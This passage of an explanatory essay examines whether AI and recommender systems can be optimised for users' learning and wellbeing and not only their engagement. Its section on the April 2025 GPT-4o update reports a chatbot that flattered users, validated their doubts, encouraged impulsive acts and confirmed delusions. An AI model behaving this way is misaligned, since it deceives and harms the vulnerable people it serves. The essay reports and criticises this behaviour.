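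Users probably welcomed some of the changes. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and people who create a character presumably want it to follow their instructions. The characters also refused fewer harmless requests and began to send pictures without being asked, which increased breadth. They were worse at some other tasks. On a standard set of hard mathematics problems, version 7 scored 50.5%, compared with 68% for the general model Meta had built it from.

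The paper names wellbeing among the purposes of these characters but reports no measure of it. The engineers describe safety filters, human review and adversarial testing, but they don't report asking users about their mood, their loneliness or whether they thought their time was well spent. A lonely person who sends 19% more messages may have found better company or may be finding it harder to stop. As in Kleinberg's model of scrolling, the message log looks the same in both cases.

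### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI made users' ratings part of the reward for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users, even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests, is usually called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

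OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

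The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers had made many candidate versions and chosen a handful for A/B testing. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

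OpenAI's staff also try out each new model by hand, in what they call a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a discussion channel about it. Both accounts agree that the company launched HH because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and the other tests looked good.

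The A/B test could not have settled the matter because it evaluated HH using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which measure much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. In version 12 of Meta's characters, the reward model had predicted people's reactions wrongly, and a live test corrected the error. HH's test users did like its replies, so a larger test of the same kind would only have confirmed this more precisely.

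OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Complaints came at once. One user mockingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to long-term satisfaction.

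People may have complained so quickly about a model that test users had liked because the loudest critics were not typical users. Another possible reason is that praise is pleasant in a single reply but irritating by the twentieth, which would fit OpenAI's explanation. A thumbs-up records only the reaction to a single reply. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued in remarks quoted by VentureBeat that people noticed because GPT-4o was so bad at flattery, and that a more skilful flatterer would be harder to detect.

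OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would let some users volunteer to try new versions before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

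Letting the testers' judgement override the metrics is the most important of these, because it would have stopped HH. It is also the hardest to keep to, because managers have to reject a version that users demonstrably prefer just because testers feel something is wrong.

### After the rollback

Restoring the previous version did not remove the problem, because the March update that OpenAI went back to, known internally as GG, also flattered people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic in a post that Fortune reported. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

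The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths.

The April update can't explain most of these cases, because it was live for only a few days and they run through the spring and summer. The cases also don't show how often such crises happen or how many ChatGPT caused. Among 800 million weekly users, many would have had a crisis anyway, and a newspaper can only count the cases it hears about. But the chatbot did confirm people's delusions in these conversations, and OpenAI was not yet searching for the signs of distress that would have shown how common this was.

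Some OpenAI employees had worried about this for years. In 2020, Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends, had access to OpenAI's language model, and many users fell in love with their AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

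OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company was building ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals, and that it paid attention to whether they returned because this showed the product was useful. Return visits are reasonable evidence that a calculator or a map is useful, but the ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw also made people more likely to come back, so it was a success by this measure. OpenAI later said that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. This is compatible with counting return visits, since somebody can return every day for five minutes.

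In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate whatever users said and pushed back against delusions. Outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. The accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI soon let users choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

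Altman followed with a "code red" at the start of December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told staff to delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that he asked in a memo for "better use of user signals". These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the Journal, using them had also greatly increased the number of daily users, and Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects.

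Besides collecting thumbs ratings, ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which is better. It did this millions of times a day, according to passages from the Journal's report that ziyunli quotes on a personal website. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on users' signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o was popular, so engineers kept using the signals for later updates, despite some colleagues' warnings that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

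OpenAI has not published how much weight it now gives to these signals. Its promise to put long-term satisfaction first could be compatible with Altman's request if "better use" means relying on feedback that people still stand by weeks later. That would be difficult to build because, as Han and colleagues warned, slow signals are harder to model.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, which seems low for a service with 800 million weekly users. Some of them protested, including one who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

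Such loyalty may mean that GPT-4o gave these people something they had long wanted and couldn't find elsewhere. They may also have come to want it through months of daily conversation with a model whose training favoured replies that people liked, which would be an induced preference shift. To tell which, OpenAI would have needed to ask people what they wanted before they started using the model.

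### Other companies

Outsiders know much less about the rest of the industry. Nie and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the methods behind Character.AI and Replika, two popular companion apps, remained opaque. But expertise moves between companies. By the time the paper on Meta's characters appeared, three of its authors had left for OpenAI or xAI, the maker of Grok.

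## Can a system be optimised for how much people learn?

A chatbot's log records within a day or so whether a user reacted with a heart or came back, but finding out whether a pupil has learned to add fractions takes a test, preferably some weeks later and without the software's help. Right answers during practice can be counted much sooner, but pupils can get more of them while learning less.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, showed this at a large high school in Turkey. Their experiment ran in autumn 2023 and covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, who had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised without AI. Others had a largely unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-4, and a third group had a guarded version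 that gave hints but withheld the answers. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared with the students who had no AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guarded chatbot | +127% | About the same |

A company that relied on practice scores would have launched the guarded chatbot, considered the plain one a decent second choice and dismissed unaided practice as the worst. On the test, students who had practised unaided did as well as those who had used the guarded chatbot and better than those who had used the plain one. The guards therefore prevented harm but, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions, did not increase learning.

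An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and then did worse on their own. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had AI were too optimistic about what they could do, so asking them how much they had learned would have been little help either.

Weaker versions of the same pattern have appeared elsewhere. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave students an AI tutor for mathematical proofs. The tutor improved their homework but had no significant effect on their exams, although the experiment had only 148 students and could have missed a modest effect.

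AI can also help people learn. Students in a university physics course learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), though they were tested immediately afterwards. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without an ordinary AI chatbot. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The experiment randomised access to the AI, but apparently not how students used it, so the two kinds of user may have differed to begin with.

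Speed is another misleading proxy for learning. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems with interactive graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. This would count as progress for a program rewarded for getting students through the material quickly, but Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that the students built less knowledge. Their working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, as FutureEd's *From the Field* points out.

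### Choosing the next exercise

Tutoring software was choosing exercises for students long before it could hold a conversation. It estimates what a student knows, predicts how much they would learn from each available exercise, and picks the one with the highest predicted gain.

A standard way to make the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats each skill as either learned or not learned. Suppose the program thinks there is a probability $L$ that a student has learned a skill, and the student then gets an answer right. The new probability is

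$$L' = \frac{L(1-s)}{L(1-s) + (1-L)g}$$

where $s$ is the chance that someone who has the skill slips up, and $g$ the chance that someone who lacks it guesses correctly. The exercise may itself have taught the student something, so the program adds $(1-L')t$, where $t$ is the chance of learning the skill from one exercise.

With invented values of $L = 0.40$, $s = 0.10$, $g = 0.20$ and $t = 0.15$, one right answer raises the estimate to 0.79 and a second raises it to 0.95. A program with a 95% threshold would then move on to the next skill. But if a chatbot is supplying the answers, a student who lacks the skill may be right 90% of the time, as often as a student who has it. A right answer is then no evidence that the student has the skill, but a program that still uses $g = 0.20$ will count the skill as learned after two of them.

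Reinforcement learning suits the problem of choosing exercises, because an exercise may improve a student's performance only several exercises later. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson had people learn German vocabulary and tested them after a delay. People whose words were chosen by an algorithm that modelled forgetting scored 108% higher than those who got words at random. People who chose their own words scored 53% higher than the random group.

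By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments with real students that compared reinforcement learning with another way of ordering the material. Reinforcement learning did better in more than half of them, but the results varied with the type of material. It did better in 11 of 14 comparisons on vocabulary and similar pairs of facts, where psychologists have good models of how memory fades. On topics that build on one another, such as the steps towards understanding fractions, no experiment found it better than every alternative tested.

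About 70% of the experiments that found some benefit compared reinforcement learning only with random ordering or other methods that nobody had shown to work well. Among those that found no benefit, 35% did. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a clear overall advantage. The evidence that reinforcement learning beats simple rules is therefore good for memorising words but much less convincing for the rest of the curriculum.

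### Memory and return visits at Duolingo

The language app Duolingo optimised one system to predict how well people would remember what they had learned, and another to get people to do a lesson. It tested both by measuring whether people came back to the app.

Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe the memory model. It assumes that the chance $p$ of remembering a word falls by half at regular intervals:

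$$p = 2^{-\Delta/h}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the time since the student last practised the word and $h$ is its half-life in that student's memory. If $h$ is four days, the student has an 84% chance of remembering the word after one day, 50% after four and 25% after eight. The model estimates $h$ from the student's record with the word, and its first version also used the word itself. The app then shows which skills are fading and puts the weakest words first in practice sessions.

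Duolingo had previously used a version of the Leitner system, a flashcard rule that doubles the wait before the next review after a right answer and halves it after a wrong one. On logs of 12.9 million sessions, the new model's predictions of how much students would remember were off by 12.8 percentage points on average, compared with 23.5 for the old rule. Always predicting the overall average of 85.9% would have been off by 17.5 points, which is still better than the old rule. The old rule was very slightly better than the new model at ranking remembered words above forgotten ones, though both were only a little better than chance.

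In live tests, the company measured the share of students who did something in the app and returned to do it again the next day:

| Comparison | Students | Any activity | New lessons | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory model against the Leitner rule | Just under 1 million | +0.3% | +0.3% | −7.3% |
| Simplified model against the first version | 3.3 million | +12.0% | +1.7% | +9.5% |

The two increases in the first row are not statistically significant, but the fall in practice is. Settles and Meeder took the fall as a good sign, because students had complained of practising material they already knew just to keep their skill meters full. Some months after the model was launched, students complained that certain words faded from the meters however often they practised them. The engineers removed the adjustments for individual words, and all three figures rose.

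Duolingo's often-quoted 12% gain is therefore relative to its earlier model, which had reduced practice. The engineers counted less practice as progress in one test and more practice as progress in the next, much as YouTube's engineers had with the number of videos people viewed. Both readings are plausible, but neither test measured whether anyone remembered more words. Duolingo could have found out by testing both groups on the same randomly chosen words a month later.

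Duolingo's other system chooses the wording of its practice reminders. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes the method, a bandit algorithm. Its reward is a completed lesson, as Duolingo explains in *Hi, it's Duo*. Health apps use similar methods to choose their prompts.

An ordinary bandit would have failed in two ways. First, it would have overrated reminders that go only to keen users, such as those who have bet on keeping up a streak of daily lessons, because many of those users would have done a lesson whatever the message said. Duolingo therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner, which brings the score closer to uplift. Second, a bandit tends to repeat its best option, but people stop responding to a message they see every day. The engineers lowered the score of any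 reminder a user had seen recently and let the score recover over time, using the same forgetting curve as for vocabulary.

They developed the method on about 200 million past reminders, then tested it against choosing reminders at random from the same pool. In *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, the machine learning engineer vicki reports that the method raised daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by more than 2%. She argues that the interests of company and learner coincide here, since people who stop practising a language soon forget it.

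That is largely fair, but the reward treats all completed lessons alike. A reminder gets full credit even when someone repeats an easy lesson just to save a streak. Settles acknowledges the tension between engagement and learning in *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, when describing Birdbrain, a later system that sets the difficulty of lessons. Lessons that are too hard make people quit, while easy ones may keep them engaged but challenge them less. If Duolingo optimised Birdbrain only for return visits, it would have a reason to err towards easy lessons.

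### A tutor trained on simulated students

A language model can be rewarded for a student's success instead of a user's approval. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this way in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), but they did not test it with real students.

They collected several possible tutor replies for each point in a set of mathematics conversations and gave each reply two marks. A model of student behaviour estimated the probability $y$ that the student's next answer would be right. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave a mark $r$ for good teaching, which covered accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the answer. The total was

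$$\text{score} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)r$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. They then trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring reply whenever two scores differed by more than 0.1.

The teaching mark is included because the easiest way to get a right answer from a student is to ask an easier question. In an example with invented numbers, one reply nearly gives away the answer ($y = 0.95$, $r = 0.30$) and another makes the student think ($y = 0.50$, $r = 0.90$). The second reply teaches better, and it scores higher when $\lambda = 0.5$ (0.70 against about 0.63) but lower when $\lambda = 0.9$ (0.54 against about 0.89).

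Training the tutor raised the predicted share of right student answers from 47% to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors in the data. The trained tutor's score for teaching was almost as high as GPT-4o's. But the student model that made these predictions also supplied the training signal, so the tutor may partly have learned what that model responds to. The conversations in the data were also partly simulated, with crowd workers playing the tutors and GPT-3.5 playing the students. Even if the predictions were right, the tutor was trained to improve the student's next answer while help was available, and in Turkey that sort of success was a poor guide to test results. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

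### LearnLM in British classrooms

Google tested a tutoring model with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, report the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The model, LearnLM, was a version of Gemini that Google had trained to teach, and the company has since built its abilities into the main Gemini models. The team did not train LearnLM on these pupils' results, so the trial measured learning but did not optimise the model for it.

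When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. Pupils in one group got a pre-written hint. Pupils in the other group chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random each time. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved 76.4% with at most two characters changed.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
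| Corrected the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat the hints by 26 percentage points on the question the pupil had just discussed, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Some drop was to be expected, because the next topic was harder to get right without new teaching.

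LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with a range of −1.4 to 12.4. The team puts the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. A qualified teacher was correcting the model, so the result doesn't show how pupils would do with the model alone. The next topic also followed soon after the help, and the team says measuring lasting effects would require keeping pupils with one kind of tutor for months.

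Of the messages the teachers changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. A tutor rewarded only for learning might also question pupils for too long, and those who gave up in frustration wouldn't learn much.

### An exam in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a real exam to test a system optimised for learning. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, from the Turkish study, also worked on this one. In the first half of 2025, students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month course in Python programming. All had the same lessons and the same guarded chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest.

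The algorithm estimates a student's starting level, learning speed and ceiling. It doesn't rely only on right and wrong answers, because beginners in programming rarely get a problem right first time and would appear never to learn anything. It tracks many possible combinations of the three values and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. Much of the evidence comes from a language model, which reads the student's work and judges how many of the attempts were serious and whether the student asked the chatbot to explain ideas or just to give the answer. The algorithm then simulates many sequences of problems, finds the one that leads to the highest predicted mastery, and gives the student the first problem in it. It repeats this process after the student's next attempt.

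At the end, students sat a written exam in person, with no digital devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. The uncertainty range is 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the overall gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling, but this assumes progress in Python is comparable to a year's progress in general skills.

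The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The rest had dropped out, been flagged for cheating or followed a different version of the programme. The two groups lost students at similar rates, which matters because losing weak students can raise a course's average score without teaching anyone more.

Students with the adaptive sequence solved no more problems than the others, but spent longer on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly all of the gain. Effort was not randomised, so the analysis can't prove that it caused the gain. The algorithm also set harder problems on average, and the evidence that this didn't cause the gain comes from a pilot with only 28 students. Still, time on the platform seems to have gone together with learning here, although it is a poor guide to value in a social media feed and the algorithm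 wasn't designed to increase it.

### Who pays for the test

The Taipei trial is good evidence that engineers can optimise a system for something in its users' interest if somebody pays for the test that measures it. The city government helped to recruit the schools and gave students a reason to sit the exam by endorsing a certificate they could use in university applications. The researchers hired graders to mark the exams.

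Measuring learning with exams is also slow and takes many students. By the usual standards, detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 700 students in each group, and Chung and colleagues had roughly 385. A second trial of the same size could easily miss a real effect. Duolingo tested its simplified memory model on 3.3 million students in two weeks, using results the app already recorded. The Taipei students took about ten times as long to reach their exam.

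Chung and colleagues got round the delay by optimising the algorithm for predicted mastery, which could be updated after every problem, and using the exam to check the result. Any tutoring company could do the same, but someone would have to repeat the exam as the software and its users changed, because a prediction of mastery can go wrong in the same way as a practice score. Schools and governments have reasons to pay for that. A company that sells app subscriptions to individuals has fewer, since its customers see their streaks every day and, if they are like the students in Turkey, overestimate how much they have learned.

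## Can a system be optimised for how people feel?

An exam can measure what pupils have learned. The nearest equivalent for feelings is a questionnaire, but most users of an app will never fill one in. The words people write are much easier to collect. In January 2012, Facebook used them to test whether its feed could change people's moods.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment in which Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for one week. In one group, each time a person loaded the feed, every friend's post that contained a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person. In another group, the same was done with posts that contained a negative word. Positive words were about twice as common in posts as negative ones, so each group had its own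 control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random.

Software then counted the emotional words in the posts that these people wrote themselves.

| Posts the feed left out | Positive words written | Negative words written | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some positive ones | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points | −3.3% |
| Some negative ones | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | −0.3% |

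The effects on emotional words were real but tiny. A tenth of a percentage point is one word in a thousand. Posts in the data averaged about 40 words, so somebody whose feed had lost cheerful posts would write one fewer positive word in roughly 25 posts. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. (The paper gives 0.001 for the smallest, but this is probably a slip, as the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.01.)

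Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood. Somebody may hold back a joke because their friends seem gloomy, without feeling any worse. Kramer and his co-authors argue that mimicry alone can't explain why hiding negative posts led people to write more positive words, but adapting to their friends' tone would also have that effect.

The effect on how much people wrote was larger and easier to interpret. Facebook needs people to post, so a 3.3% fall in writing gives it a commercial reason to keep cheerful posts in the feed, regardless of their effect on mood. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

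Publication caused an outcry because nobody had asked these people whether they wanted to take part. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company did not have to follow the American rules on research with human subjects, but he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

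The dispute was partly about what counts as research. If Facebook had made the same change to increase clicks and kept the results to itself, the experiment would have been an ordinary A/B test. In *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, a group of journal editors wrote that studies of forum posts and YouTube videos had long raised similar questions about consent.

### Ranking by survey answers

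A feed can also rank posts by predicted survey answers, as YouTube's does with star ratings. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, reports that Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached a lot of people. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and the feed moved those posts down. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The engineers then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds and didn't reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman told the Times that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

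This question measured people's judgement more than their feelings, since a post can be bad for the world and still make someone laugh. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that, according to former employees, Facebook chose the question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company can therefore use users' survey answers to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote.

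Cunningham and colleagues based their review on public evidence and a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts in their rankings. One platform said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Such a model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers, so it can improve a feed slightly on average while often being wrong about a particular person and post.

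The review also gives a reason to doubt Facebook's decision to weaken the demotion. Launch tests usually last a week or two, but the effects of better content can take longer to appear. YouTube lost 0.5% of its watch time in the three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, then recovered the loss and gained more within three months. When Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. If Facebook tested the stronger demotion for only a few weeks, the fall in visits might have reversed later.

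Showing that any of this improves people's lives is much harder. Changes to ranking can affect narrow experiences, such as how often teenagers get unwanted messages from strangers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced unpleasant comparisons with other people by 2% but didn't change wellbeing.

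An experiment planned to the usual standards needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 39,000 to detect a change of 0.02. All of them have to answer the questionnaire. A large platform can do this occasionally to check a major decision, but not for every adjustment.

Leaving Facebook improved mood by only 0.06 standard deviations, so we would expect small effects from changes in ranking. A better ranking could in principle do more than leaving, because it would keep what people value about the site. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. For example, videos about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but very harmful to someone with an eating disorder.

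The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest recent attempt to find such a ranking. Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with five standard questions, such as whether people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. Over six months, their five alternative rankings made no detectable difference to the answers, although they slightly reduced partisan hostility. People's reports of their experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. These reports covered whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world.

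Most of this decline came from two rankings, one that added news to the feed and one that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. News is often upsetting, and posts from strangers may have displaced posts that people valued. The ranking that added news was also one of the two that clearly reduced hostility, so a ranking can improve how people see their opponents while making the feed less pleasant to use. Nobody designed these rankings to improve mood, so the experiment doesn't rule out a feed that could.

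### Deciding when to send a prompt

Some health apps train on reports of how people feel. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system in which users who felt stressed could ask an app for help. A bandit algorithm chose among ten types of stress-management exercise, and its reward was the reduction in stress. This is much easier than improving someone's life in general, because the user has asked for help with a specific problem and can soon tell whether the exercise worked.

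Apps send most prompts without being asked, so they also have to decide whether to interrupt the user. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, is one of the best-documented examples. Its reward is the number of steps the user takes, which a wristband can count without the user reporting anything, but an app that sent breathing exercises could use the same method.

In the first trial, 44 adults used HeartSteps for six weeks. At five times each day, chosen by each person, the software decided at random whether to send a suggestion suited to the weather, location and time of day. It could suggest a walk or a break from sitting. Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial because it randomises each decision instead of assigning each person to one group for the whole study. It measures uplift directly by comparing the half-hours after a suggestion with similar half-hours after the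 software decided not to send one.

On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people would otherwise have taken in the next half-hour, a gain that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, or about half a minute of walking, while suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but this effect shrank over the following weeks. In another experiment, daily motivational text messages added 729 steps a day at first, but that gain also faded.

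A system rewarded only for the next half-hour would overlook part of this problem. Each message still adds a few steps, so the system would keep sending them, and people would learn to ignore them. Liao and colleagues designed the second version of HeartSteps to take this into account. At each decision point, it uses these elements:

- **The state** is what the app knows about the moment: where the person is, the temperature, how much they have walked in the past half-hour and the day before, and how active they usually are at this time. It also records whether a message would be unsafe, for instance because the person may be driving.
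- **The action** is to send a walking suggestion or not.
- **The reward** is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, which stops a few very long walks from dominating the results.

The state also includes a "dosage" $X$, which represents how much the app has bothered this person recently:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + e_{t+1}$$

Here $e_{t+1}$ is 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision point and 0 otherwise. With five decision points a day, a message keeps 77% of its original weight after a day and about 17% after a week.

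From the dosage, the app estimates a cost $\eta(X)$, which is the number of future steps it expects to lose by sending another message now. It sends the suggestion with probability

$$P\big(\text{benefit} > \eta(X)\big)$$

where the benefit is the gain in steps the app expects over the next half-hour, given its uncertainty about how this person responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app's best guess for the benefit is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the cost is 0.05, it sends the message 69% of the time. If the person has had a lot of messages and the cost is 0.20, it sends the message 16% of the time. The app updates its estimates every night from that person's own responses.

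The engineers also keep the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1, so there is always some chance that the app will do the opposite of what looks best. People walk a few steps less as a result, but researchers can still compare what happens with and without a message after the algorithm has learned when to send one.

Duolingo's method gives people a different reminder when one has lost its effect through repetition, whereas HeartSteps can send nothing. A company that wants people to open its app has less reason to include that option.

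A later version of the study lasts a year. Under the plan in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, every participant gets the app, which randomises its suggestions throughout. The study can therefore show whether a suggestion still works in the tenth month, but without a comparison group it can't show whether people end up fitter with the app than without it.

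### Therapy chatbots

Established questionnaires measure depression and anxiety, and patients in a trial have a reason to fill them in. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

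Among participants with depression, the average symptom score fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Four weeks after the treatment period, the drops had reached 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and worries about eating also improved more with Therabot. People spent about six hours with it on average, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

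Dartmouth announced an average 51% reduction in depression symptoms. Judging by the waiting-list group, about two fifths of that improvement would have happened anyway. The remaining difference is still large, but people on a waiting list know that they aren't being treated, so the trial can't separate the effect of what Therabot said from the effects of expecting help and having somewhere to turn every day. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety.

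The team optimised Therabot to write what experts thought a good therapist would write, and used the trial results only to check whether this helped. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project, told *MIT Technology Review* that an early version trained on online conversations about mental health had answered sad messages with despairing ones. A version trained on transcripts of therapy sessions picked up clichés, such as blaming the patient's mother. The team then wrote its own example conversations, based on treatments with good evidence behind them, and trained existing language models to imitate those.

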